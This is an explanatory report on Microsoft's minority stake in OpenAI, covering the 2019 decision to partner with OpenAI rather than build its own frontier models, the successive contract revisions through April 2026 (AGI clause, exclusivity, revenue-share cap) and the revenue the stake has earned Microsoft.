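# Microsoft's minority stake in OpenAI compared with building its own frontier AI models

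## What did Microsoft choose in 2019, and what was the alternative?

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and over the next few years it promised about $12 billion more. In return it got part-ownership of OpenAI and the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products. So when Microsoft put AI assistants into Word, Windows and its search engine Bing, it relied mostly on OpenAI's models. It could have tried to train its own instead, as Google did.

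A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Organisations that train such models, like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. A cloud provider rents out computing from its datacentres, as Microsoft does through Azure. Amazon and Google are the other big providers. Google has also long trained leading models, which is a large part of why Microsoft was worried in 2019.

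### Training a model and running it

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict text. Training sets those numbers. The model predicts a missing or following word in a passage, and a program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, connected closely enough to act as one machine, running for weeks or months. The developer pays for all of this, including experiments and failed attempts, before the model brings in any revenue.

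Running a model means using its trained parameters to answer a request. One answer takes very little computing compared with training, but that computing is repeated for every request, so a product with hundreds of millions of users needs a great many chips to keep up.

Both jobs need large datacentres, which are buildings full of servers with enough power and cooling to run them. The same chips can, to a fair extent, do either job, so a company can train models on a cluster one year and use it to answer customers' requests the next.

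A company can sell AI products without training its own models, as long as it runs models or pays someone who does. If it builds its own, it hires the researchers, pays for the training and owns the result, even if that turns out worse than a rival's. If it gets models from a partner, it can pick a lab that already looks good and skip much of the research, but it then depends on people it does not employ. In 2019, Microsoft chose to partner with OpenAI and also took a minority stake, which is ownership of less than half of a company and does not by itself bring control.

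### Three years of doubt

Microsoft did not recognize OpenAI's promise early and back it confidently. Its dealings with OpenAI are unusually well documented because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later fell out with it, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and the case made hundreds of internal documents public. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of them and warned that they are a partial record, selected by Musk's side to support his claims.

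When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his staff whether anyone had invited them to take part. The list of donors included Amazon's cloud business but not Microsoft. By August 2016, Sam Altman, who later became OpenAI's chief executive, had negotiated what he described to Musk as a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. Microsoft's reasons were then mostly about marketing. An internal slide deck mentioned a "halo effect" for Azure's new AI chips and the chance to win a well-known customer from Amazon. Nadella gave a similar account in 2026, testifying that Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap computing early on and expected promotional benefits in exchange (Quartz, 2026).

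The marketing case had limits. In 2017 OpenAI asked for 10,000 servers with Nvidia chips to train a system that could beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google. Early in 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips that do most AI computing). Harry Shum, who ran AI research at Microsoft, had visited the lab and seen no immediate breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's name for a system that would match world experts across many fields.

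### The June 2019 email

About a year later Scott had changed his mind. On 12 June 2019 he emailed Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, under the subject line "Thoughts on OpenAI". The email became public in the spring of 2024 through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google (Fortune, 2024). Confino (2024) credited the exchange with kick-starting Microsoft's AI investment. Most of the four pages of Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019) are redacted, but the legible part is specific about what had alarmed Scott.

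Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI and Google's two AI labs were competing over game-playing stunts, and he called that a mistake. Language models changed his view. In 2018 Google had released BERT, a model that was good at interpreting text. Microsoft tried to reproduce the larger version, which had 340 million parameters, tiny by later standards. Even with Google's design to copy, this took about six months because Microsoft's computing infrastructure was inadequate. Google had had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started, so by Scott's count it had gained a year to put the model into products and move on to bigger ones.

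He could see the effect in products that competed with Microsoft's. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by 10 percentage points because of BERT-like models, and he found Gmail's auto-complete "scarily good". He wrote that Microsoft had very capable machine-learning people in Bing, computer vision and speech, but that the core deep-learning groups within those teams were very small. Even with more resources, they would have to learn how to work at scale. He considered Microsoft "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

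Nadella replied the same day, copying in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. He called the message he had received a "very good email" that explained why he wanted to do the deal "and also why we will then ensure our infra folks execute".

In the legible text, Scott showed that Microsoft was behind, but not that it was unable to catch up. The same facts could also be a reason to spend heavily on Microsoft's own teams, and Gates apparently saw them that way. According to Nadella's deposition, which GeekWire quotes, Gates was clear about "wanting us to just do our own". Outsiders were also puzzled by Microsoft's choice, and one pointed out to Fortune (2019) that the company already had Microsoft Research, one of the most respected private research institutions in the world.

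Two further considerations seem to have settled Microsoft's decision. Nadella testified that he and Scott thought OpenAI's line of research was more promising than the other approaches. OpenAI was building large language models on the transformer, the neural-network design that also underlies BERT, so Microsoft was betting partly on that method and on the people pushing it hardest. OpenAI had also just created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and Hood noted in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from selling it computing on Azure than from the capped return on its shares.

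Computing was also scarce, which made it harder for Microsoft to both back OpenAI and develop its own models. Nadella testified in May 2026 that the decision to invest was a "one-way door", GeekWire reported. Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so backing OpenAI left fewer machines for the AI researchers it already employed. "We were outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development", he said. Microsoft was a defendant and wanted the jury to see how much risk it had taken, but Nadella's account fits with what Scott wrote in 2019, when his main complaint was weak infrastructure.

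Microsoft had to learn to build the large clusters it had lacked for BERT whether it invested in OpenAI or built its own models, because OpenAI was going to train on Azure. The deal gave Microsoft's engineers a demanding outside customer to build them for.

OpenAI (2019) said it agreed to the deal because its research needed a lot of capital to pay for computing power. Building a product was the obvious way to raise the money, but that would have changed OpenAI's focus. It preferred to license some of its technology and let Microsoft do most of the selling.

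### What Microsoft paid, and in what form

The money came in three main rounds.

- **July 2019: $1 billion.** Microsoft (2019) announced the investment on 22 July as part of a multiyear computing partnership. The agreement also contained an option for a second billion, according to GeekWire. OpenAI's chairman, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that Microsoft now owned a "significant but not majority" stake in the for-profit arm.
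- **March 2021: up to $2 billion.** The companies kept this round quiet until January 2023.
- **January 2023: a reported $10 billion.** The companies did not publish the figure. A person familiar with the discussions gave it to the press, and Fortune (2023) reported it as a total over multiple years.

Microsoft and OpenAI began negotiating the 2023 round in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out on 30 November. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI executive, testified that the goal people cited most inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott needed to see that number to justify the next investment. In an April 2022 email, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was referring to the 1980s, when IBM let Microsoft, then a small supplier, provide the operating system for its personal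 computer.

The commitment then stopped growing. In the autumn of 2023 Altman asked for billions more, and Nadella seemed open to it until OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman that November, according to a New York Times account that The Decoder summarised. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, put its total funding commitments at $13.0 billion, of which it had funded $11.9 billion by 30 June 2026. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), by staff at the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, gave $13.75 billion because it included $750 million that the press had reported for October 2024. Microsoft's figure is the better one to use, because its total was still $13.0 billion almost two years later.

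It is harder to tell how much of this reached OpenAI as cash. Fortune described the $1 billion invested in 2019 as cash, some of which might well return to Microsoft as payment for Azure. For the 2023 round, by contrast, Albergotti (2023) reported in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment*, citing people familiar with the agreement, that a significant portion of the funding was to arrive in stages as cloud computing and that Microsoft had wired only a fraction of the $10 billion by November 2023. Microsoft's annual report gives the amount funded without dividing it between cash and computing.

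The division matters less than it seems, because much of the cash would return to Microsoft anyway. FTC staff found that partnerships of this kind require the AI developer to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud. They called this "circular spending" and noted that it may reduce the investor's potential losses. If a billion dollars returns as Azure sales, Microsoft's net cost is the cost of supplying the computing, which is presumably less than a billion. However, chips used for OpenAI cannot be used for anyone else at the same time.

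### What the money bought, and the cost that remained

For its $13 billion, Microsoft acquired shares that amounted to roughly a quarter of OpenAI by mid-2026. It also got an IP licence, which lets it use OpenAI's models and related technology in its own products. OpenAI became a very large Azure customer, and it pays Microsoft a percentage of its sales (a revenue share). These four benefits can change independently. For example, the shares could lose most of their value while Microsoft could still use the licensed technology, or OpenAI could thrive and buy its computing elsewhere.

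Together they let Microsoft avoid much of the cost of training frontier models. OpenAI employs the researchers, chooses the experiments and pays for the computing, including training runs that disappoint. Microsoft financed part of this work through its investment, but its contribution was capped.

It did not avoid the cost of datacentres. Somebody had to build the machines on which OpenAI trained, and Microsoft also needed machines to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Microsoft's accounts give an idea of the scale:

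| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Funding paid to OpenAI, 2019 to June 2026 | $11.9 billion |
| Depreciation, year to June 2024 | $15.2 billion |
| Depreciation, year to June 2026 | $34.3 billion |
| Leases signed but not yet begun, mostly for datacentres | $329.1 billion |

Depreciation is the part of the cost of buildings and equipment that a company charges against each year's profit as they wear out. Microsoft's depreciation in the latest year was nearly three times everything it had paid into OpenAI in seven years. The leases, some of which are conditional, will start between the 2027 and 2033 financial years and total about 25 times the whole OpenAI commitment.

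These sums cover all of Microsoft's business, including offices and cloud customers who have nothing to do with OpenAI, and Microsoft earns revenue by renting out much of the capacity. Microsoft would also have needed datacentres to train its own models, perhaps just as many, so the spending doesn't count against the partnership itself. But it does show that getting into frontier AI cost Microsoft more than $13 billion.

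The saving has to be in research and training, but Microsoft's accounts don't show it clearly. Microsoft books AI training under research and development, which cost $35.6 billion in the year to June 2026. That figure also includes the cost of engineers who work on Windows, Office and Xbox, and the company does not report training separately. Research and development fell from 12% of revenue to 11% over the year, which is consistent with someone else paying for much of the training, but revenue was growing so fast that the fall is weak evidence.

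Since 2024 Microsoft has both kept its partnership with OpenAI, which it most recently renewed in April 2026, and trained its own models under the name MAI. It attributes the latest rise in its research spending partly to computing capacity, AI talent and data, so it now bears some of the training costs it avoided in 2019.

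## What rights and payments does the contract give each side?

Microsoft and OpenAI have revised their agreement several times since 2019. Most revisions gave OpenAI more freedom to work with Microsoft's rivals and gave Microsoft later end dates and firmer promises about what it kept. The companies announce each revision in a short summary but keep the contract private, so a few important numbers come only from press reports. The exception is the 36-page agreement from 2019, which became public as an exhibit at the Musk trial, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

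### 2019 to 2023: capped profits and a single cloud

At first, Microsoft was entitled to a share of the profits of OpenAI's for-profit arm, up to a cap. The cap for the earliest investors combined, including Microsoft, was about $100 billion, according to investor documents that The Information, a technology news site, described in December 2024.

In 2019 OpenAI called Microsoft its "preferred partner" for selling its technology, and the companies later described Microsoft's IP rights as exclusive. Under an exclusive licence, OpenAI could sell ChatGPT to anyone, but it could not let Amazon or Google build its models into their own products the way Microsoft did.

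Microsoft was also OpenAI's only supplier of computing power until January 2025, NBC San Diego reported. OpenAI could therefore grow only as fast as Microsoft was willing to build datacentres for it.

Each company has paid the other a share of certain sales. OpenAI gives Microsoft 20% of its revenue, a figure The Information first reported in October 2024, according to Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*. Neither company has announced the percentage. Microsoft paid OpenAI part of what it earned from Bing and from the Azure OpenAI Service, which sells OpenAI's models to other businesses. Microsoft subtracts those payments from its internal figures for OpenAI's revenue share, a source told TechCrunch (*Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft*, 2025). The leaked figures for OpenAI's payments are therefore lower than 20% of its sales.

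### January 2025: first refusal in place of exclusive computing

On 21 January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture in which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank would build AI datacentres. The same day Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's sole supplier of computing and took a right of first refusal on new capacity instead. OpenAI had to give Microsoft the chance to provide any extra computing before going elsewhere. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plan to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training, and OpenAI made what Microsoft called a "new, large Azure commitment" of unstated size.

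Microsoft (2025) said the rest of the contract would stay in place until 2030. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and infrastructure technology in products such as Copilot, its AI assistant. The two companies continued to share revenue with each other. OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software sends requests to its models, remained exclusive to Azure. Software companies could buy access from either OpenAI or Microsoft, and Microsoft earned money both ways because the requests ran in its datacentres.

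### October 2025: a shareholding without a profit cap

The largest revision came on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The change removed the cap on investors' returns and converted Microsoft's capped claim into a stake of roughly 27%, which OpenAI (2025) valued at about $135 billion.

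The 27% is "as-converted" and "diluted", meaning that it counts every claim that can convert into shares as if it already had, including claims held by employees and the nonprofit foundation. The figure would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. Microsoft's percentage falls whenever OpenAI sells new shares to others, and it had dropped to about 25% by June 2026. Microsoft states in its annual report that its liquidation rights differ from its ownership percentage, so it would not simply receive a quarter of OpenAI's assets if the company closed and distributed them.

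OpenAI also contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had given it the chance to supply all of OpenAI's additional cloud computing. The companies did not announce how many years the purchases would take.

Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032, two years longer than before. Its rights to OpenAI's research would end in 2030 at the latest. The companies defined "research" as the confidential methods for developing models, along with models that OpenAI intended only for internal use or for research. The definition excluded a model's architecture, its weights (the trained parameters) and the code for running and adjusting it, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of those.

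Microsoft can use the weights and the code that runs them to offer OpenAI's models to its customers. The methods would be more useful for training a comparable model of its own from scratch, but Microsoft loses access to new methods sooner than to new weights and code.

OpenAI gained several smaller freedoms:

- It could develop products jointly with other companies. Those that used the API had to stay on Azure, but the rest could run on any cloud.
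- It could sell API access to US national security agencies on any cloud.
- It could release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, if they met certain capability criteria.
- It could keep its planned consumer devices to itself, because Microsoft's rights no longer covered them.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* called the revised agreement "a careful adjustment, not a split". The licence would run through 2032, while exclusivity would last until AGI arrived. Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, was therefore too generous to Microsoft in writing that the deal extended the exclusive partnership through 2032.

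Microsoft's exclusive license lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investment and partners, the two companies issued a joint statement to reassure people that nothing had changed, writing that Microsoft "maintains its exclusive license". They ended the exclusive license on 27 April.

### April 2026: the current terms

The agreement of 27 April 2026 is the one now in force. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same text, with these terms:

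- OpenAI can serve all its products to customers on any cloud.
- Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner". OpenAI's products come to Azure before any other cloud, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" the features that they need.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is now non-exclusive.
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share.
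- OpenAI goes on paying its revenue share to Microsoft through 2030, at the same percentage and regardless of its technical progress, up to a total cap.
- Microsoft remains a major shareholder.

Read literally, the exception to the Azure-first rule applies only if Microsoft both cannot support a product and chooses not to. This plausibly means that when OpenAI needs something Azure lacks, Microsoft may build it and keep the right to offer the product first. The companies gave no minimum length for Azure's head start, so the rule could bring Microsoft months of extra sales or almost none.

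The April text also leaves out some of the October terms, including the $250 billion of Azure purchases, the rights to research methods and the limits on how Microsoft may use OpenAI's technology to develop AGI. Since the text describes an amended agreement and not a new one, these terms probably still stand. At least the Azure purchases seem to, since *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, October 2026) still described the $250 billion as planned.

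| Term | 2019 to 2023 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's shares | Claim on profits, up to a cap | No change | About 27%, no profit cap | No change (about 25% by June, after new share sales) |
| Licence | Technology from before AGI | Models and infrastructure, to 2030 | Models and products to 2032, even after AGI; research methods to 2030 or AGI | Models and products to 2032 |
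| Exclusivity | Computing only from Azure; exclusive licence | First refusal on new computing; API only on Azure | No first refusal; exclusive licence and Azure-only API until AGI, with exceptions | Non-exclusive licence; any cloud, but Azure first, with an exception |
| OpenAI pays Microsoft | 20% of revenue (reported) | Same, to 2030 | Same, until a panel verifies AGI | Same, to 2030, under a total cap |
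| Microsoft pays OpenAI | Part of Bing and Azure OpenAI revenue | Same | No change announced | Nothing |
| Azure purchases | All of OpenAI's cloud computing | New commitment, amount unpublished | A further $250 billion | Not mentioned |
| AGI clause | OpenAI alone decides; Microsoft's licence stops at AGI | Same | Panel must verify; exclusivity, revenue share and research rights stop | Payments no longer depend on AGI |
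| Microsoft's own AGI work | Not without OpenAI | Not without OpenAI | Allowed, with computing limits if it uses OpenAI's technology | Not mentioned |

### How the AGI clause worked

OpenAI's charter commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Giving the first AGI to a single investor would have been hard to reconcile with that commitment, which is presumably why OpenAI offered in 2019 to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from that first announcement to April 2026.

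Under the original clause, if OpenAI built a system that it believed met the definition of AGI, it could declare that AGI had arrived and cut off Microsoft's access, which otherwise ran through 2030. Fortune (2025) reported that the declaration was OpenAI's decision alone. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati wrote that the decision lay with OpenAI's board and called the clause the only risk to Microsoft's access.

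It is less clear what Microsoft would have lost. Willison describes its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology as becoming "null and void". The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" suggests instead that Microsoft would have kept the older models but received none of the new ones. Keeping the older models might not have helped Microsoft for long, because customers would soon have wanted the better models that OpenAI was selling directly.

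The definition of AGI was also a problem. The 2019 contract described it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", nearly the same wording as OpenAI's charter. That is a reasonable goal for a research lab but a poor test for a contract. It doesn't specify the tasks or how to measure performance on them, so two honest people could disagree about whether a model qualified. OpenAI would also make the judgement itself and would gain from declaring that it had reached AGI. Fortune reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration and that people saw the clause as possible leverage for OpenAI, which could use the threat in negotiations without carrying it out.

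In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on a financial test for AGI. According to The Information's report, which Willison quotes from TechCrunch's summary, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This evidence is second-hand, because it comes from a news report about documents that OpenAI gave to investors, and neither company has published the clause.

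Tying AGI to $100 billion of profit made sense as a contract term, although people have mocked it as a definition of intelligence. Microsoft's main fear was that OpenAI would declare AGI and leave before Microsoft had earned its return. Under the profit test, OpenAI could do so only once it had technology capable of generating enough profit to pay the early investors everything they were owed. The test still left room for argument because it required only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have relied on a forecast before earning the money.

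In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI before the declaration took effect. They did not name the panel's members or publish a test for verifying the claim. In a February 2026 statement, they said the contract's definition of AGI was unchanged, but again did not give the definition.

The panel mattered less because the companies also reduced what depended on AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now continue through 2032 and would cover models from after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails". The worst outcome for Microsoft, losing the models its products ran on, was therefore no longer a consequence of reaching AGI. If the panel confirmed AGI, that would still have ended OpenAI's revenue share and Microsoft's access to research methods, and exclusivity would have lasted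 only until AGI.

The April 2026 agreement removed most of the AGI clause's remaining effects. OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and there is no exclusivity left for AGI to end. Willison concluded that, "as far as I can tell", the clause was dead, and noted that the technology news site The Verge had reached the same conclusion. They seem to be right for practical purposes. If the October term survives, the panel's only remaining use would be to end Microsoft's access to research methods a little before 2030.

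### Limits on Microsoft's own AGI research

Until October 2025, the contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI without OpenAI, TechRepublic reported. By accepting this term, Microsoft gave up the most ambitious version of building its own models. It could evidently still train some models, since it was developing its MAI models before the ban ended. But a frontier research programme costs billions of dollars, which is harder to justify if a contract forbids the programme from reaching its goal.

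Since October 2025 Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which the contract previously banned. A narrower limit still applies. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone has declared AGI, its models must stay within compute thresholds, which cap the computing that goes into them. OpenAI has reason to want this limit, because without it Microsoft could apply OpenAI's methods with more chips than OpenAI could afford and overtake it.

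The companies did not publish the thresholds, saying only that they were significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. That left Microsoft with room in 2025, but a fixed limit becomes more restrictive as training runs grow. Microsoft can avoid the limit by using none of OpenAI's technology. This may be hard to prove, since its engineers have had access to OpenAI's methods for years, and it would mean giving up one of the more useful parts of the partnership while Microsoft is learning to build its own models.

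### How soon OpenAI would reach the cap

OpenAI's payments are capped at $38 billion, according to The Information, which cited one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) repeated the figure. Reuters could not immediately verify it, and neither company responded immediately, according to The Standard's *OpenAI Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at US$38 billion*.

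If OpenAI's sales stayed at $50 billion a year, a 20% share would be $10 billion a year, and OpenAI would reach the cap after 3.8 years. If the count began in late April 2026, that would be early in 2030, and Microsoft would lose less than a year of payments.

OpenAI would reach the cap much sooner if its sales grew. Suppose it sells $40 billion in the first year, $60 billion in the second and $90 billion in the third. It would pay Microsoft $8 billion, $12 billion and $18 billion, reaching the $38 billion cap. Payments would stop in the spring of 2029, just as OpenAI's sales became very large. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) forecasts that OpenAI will reach the cap earlier, around 2028.

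The Information reported that OpenAI might have owed as much as $135 billion through 2030 before the change, so the $38 billion cap could save it up to $97 billion. At the contract's 20% rate, which has not changed, payments of $135 billion imply total sales of $675 billion. If OpenAI meets its most optimistic forecasts and reaches that total, the capped payments will come to less than 6% of sales.

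OpenAI would reach the cap only if its sales totaled $190 billion from May 2026 to the end of 2030, an average of about $41 billion a year. If sales were lower, it would pay the full 20% throughout. Microsoft has therefore given up part of its gain from OpenAI's success without taking on any extra loss from its failure.

These sums assume that all of OpenAI's sales count and that the cap covers only payments made after April 2026. Neither point is public. For sales through other clouds, OpenAI could count either the full price the customer pays or only the part that reaches OpenAI. Earlier payments probably matter less. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* gives figures totaling about $1.4 billion for 2024 and the first nine months of 2025. Including them would bring the date forward by less than two months at $10 billion a year, although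 payments made after September 2025 would add to that.

### Who gave up more in April?

Judging by the headline number, Microsoft seems to have fared very badly in April. Revenue-share payments are also worth more to Microsoft than ordinary sales of the same size, because it has to supply chips and electricity to earn a dollar from Azure but spends almost nothing to collect a dollar of revenue share.

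Still, $97 billion overstates Microsoft's loss. That figure depends on very fast growth at OpenAI. Microsoft also owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so roughly $24 billion of the money OpenAI saved would belong indirectly to Microsoft, before taxes and any further fall in its ownership percentage.

The comparison also depends on when, if ever, the panel would have verified AGI. Under the October terms, payments would have stopped as soon as it did, whereas under the April terms they stop when OpenAI reaches the cap or at the end of 2030. If PitchBook is right about 2028, Microsoft gains on the revenue share if the panel would have verified AGI before then, and loses if the panel would have done so later or never. Microsoft could reasonably have accepted the cap if it expected rapid progress or did not want billions of dollars to depend on the opinion of a few experts.

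Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue it earns from OpenAI's models. TechCrunch pointed out that Microsoft does not report what it earns from Bing's use of the models or from the Azure OpenAI Service, so the amount saved is unknown. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models through 2032, but it still has to pay for the computing, as it would with a model of its own. An in-house model is therefore worth its training costs only if it is better, cheaper to run or more suitable for a particular job.

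The loss of exclusivity is the hardest part to value. A business that wants OpenAI's models but keeps its data with Amazon or Google now has much less reason to open an Azure account. Microsoft kept the Azure-first rule, but that is worth much less than being the only seller.

OpenAI gave up its income from Microsoft's sales and its power to end payments by achieving AGI. In return, it could sell through every major cloud, and the total it would owe Microsoft under the revenue share was capped. The cap was important because OpenAI was preparing to go public, and The Information reported that it could strengthen the company's long-term pitch to investors.

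PitchBook's analysts argue that OpenAI's $852 billion valuation assumes the company will cover its own costs before its infrastructure bills peak, and that it cannot do this without the cap. If they are right, Microsoft had its own reason to agree to the cap. It owned a quarter of OpenAI and expected $250 billion of orders from it, so it stood to lose far more if OpenAI ran out of money than from a smaller revenue share.

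In June, *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) reported that market watchers still counted the revenue share among OpenAI's structural problems despite the cap, along with thin margins and continuing losses. Their concern is reasonable because the cap doesn't help OpenAI at first. OpenAI pays the full 20% until it has paid $38 billion, and it is short of cash during those years.

PitchBook also warned that the terms after 2030 are undisclosed. Microsoft's licence continues for two years after OpenAI's payments end, and neither company has announced what Microsoft would have to pay to keep using OpenAI's models after 2032.

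## What has the OpenAI stake earned Microsoft?

Microsoft gains from OpenAI through Azure sales, a share of OpenAI's revenue, the products it builds on OpenAI's models and the OpenAI shares it owns, and some of these gains are much more certain than others. OpenAI's payments brought Microsoft $24.1 billion of revenue in the year to June 2026. At the latest reported price, its OpenAI shares would be worth about $310 billion, 26 times what it paid, but Microsoft has shown no sign of selling them. Its accounts record a total gain of only about $0.2 billion on the investment over the last three financial years.

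### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

Microsoft has to disclose its business with OpenAI because accounting rules treat OpenAI as a "related party" of Microsoft. For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 June, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share. That was about 7% of the $331.8 billion in total revenue that Microsoft (2026) announced in July.

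The payments rose from an average of $6 billion a quarter in fiscal 2026 to $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026. That was about 11% of the $92.3 billion total in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, pointed out that Microsoft made more from OpenAI that quarter than from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licensing and Surface devices.

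These figures cover only what OpenAI itself owes Microsoft. If a bank pays Microsoft to use OpenAI's models through Azure, or buys Copilot for its staff, that money is not in the $24.1 billion.

Microsoft doesn't divide the $24.1 billion between computing and the revenue share, and 24matins noted that the details remain unclear. But most of it must be for computing. OpenAI's sales for the year were surely below $50 billion, and at the reported rate of 20%, even $50 billion would have produced a revenue share of only $10 billion, leaving about $14 billion for Azure.

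Very little of Microsoft's recent revenue from OpenAI is its own investment coming back, though that was a reasonable worry in 2023, and FTC staff had described "circular spending" in partnerships like this one. Microsoft had paid in $11.6 billion by the end of September 2025, according to a filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* (2025), and $11.9 billion by the end of June 2026. So it put about $0.3 billion into OpenAI in nine months, while OpenAI's business with it probably came to $18 billion or more. OpenAI must have covered nearly all of that from its own sales and other investors' money.

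OpenAI also accounts for most of what Microsoft calls its AI business. *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* (界面, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Nadella described this business as on course for $37 billion a year as of the March 2026 quarter, and that Microsoft did not update the figure in July. Dividing $24.1 billion by $37 billion gives 65%. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported a slightly higher estimate.

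Both percentages are rough, because the $24.1 billion is a twelve-month total while the $37 billion is one quarter's figure annualised. OpenAI's payments were rising, so by March they were probably above their average for the year, which would favour the higher estimate. It is also unclear whether Microsoft counts everything OpenAI buys as AI revenue. Still, only a large error would bring OpenAI's share below half.

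### How much of that is profit?

Microsoft publishes its revenue from OpenAI and the amount OpenAI still owes it, but not the costs of earning that revenue. Supplying computing costs far more than collecting a revenue share, so Microsoft's profit on the $24.1 billion could vary widely depending on how much came from each and on the price OpenAI negotiated for computing.

Microsoft kept 47% of its fiscal 2026 revenue as operating profit, meaning profit before interest, tax and investment results. At the same margin, its OpenAI business would have earned it about $11 billion that year. That margin is probably too high for the Azure part of the business, because much of Microsoft's profit comes from software, which costs very little to copy, and a customer that buys billions of dollars' worth of computing can usually get a discount.

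OpenAI brought Microsoft $34.1 billion of revenue from July 2025 to September 2026. An average margin of 35% on that revenue would repay Microsoft's entire $11.9 billion investment. If a fifth of the revenue, about $6.8 billion, was revenue share and nearly all profit, Azure would have needed a margin of only 19% to cover the rest of the investment. These figures exclude what OpenAI paid Microsoft before July 2025.

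Microsoft has quite likely earned back its investment by doing business with OpenAI, without selling any of its shares. That conclusion is tentative, because nobody outside the companies can check the profit margin on that business.

Microsoft's gain from OpenAI's business also depends on what Microsoft would otherwise have done with the machines OpenAI used. Chips are scarce, and other customers would have rented at least some of that capacity. If they would have paid nearly as much, OpenAI's business added little to Microsoft's profit, whatever the margin on it. But if Microsoft would not have built the datacentres without OpenAI, most of the profit is a gain from the partnership.

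Microsoft's overall margin doesn't show how profitable its sales to OpenAI were. The margin rose from 45.6% to 46.8% in fiscal 2026, so any low-margin sales to OpenAI were evidently not large enough to lower it. But OpenAI accounted for only 7% of revenue, and savings elsewhere could have offset a poor margin on those sales.

### Selling OpenAI's models to everyone else

The value of OpenAI's models inside Microsoft's own products is the hardest of the four gains to measure. If about 65% to 70% of Microsoft's $37 billion AI business came from OpenAI, the remaining $11 billion to $13 billion a year came from other customers, including companies that rent AI models on Azure and those that pay for Copilot.

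Microsoft announced that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for Word, Excel and other office software, had over 30 million paid seats, or single-user subscriptions, by July 2026. Microsoft doesn't publish Copilot's revenue, but with 30 million seats, every $10 a month it collects per seat adds up to $3.6 billion a year.

Not all of that is a return on the OpenAI deal. Microsoft pays for the computing behind each answer, and customers are paying partly for the link to their documents and email, which Microsoft built. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would presumably have sold an assistant based on another model, so the return should be measured by how much more it has earned, and how much sooner, than it would have with the best alternative.

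That difference was probably large in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead and Microsoft had nothing comparable of its own. It should be smaller now that several labs sell strong models. Some customers may also have renewed their Office or Azure contracts because Microsoft had good AI to offer, a benefit that would not appear as AI revenue.

### Why OpenAI's losses reduce Microsoft's profit

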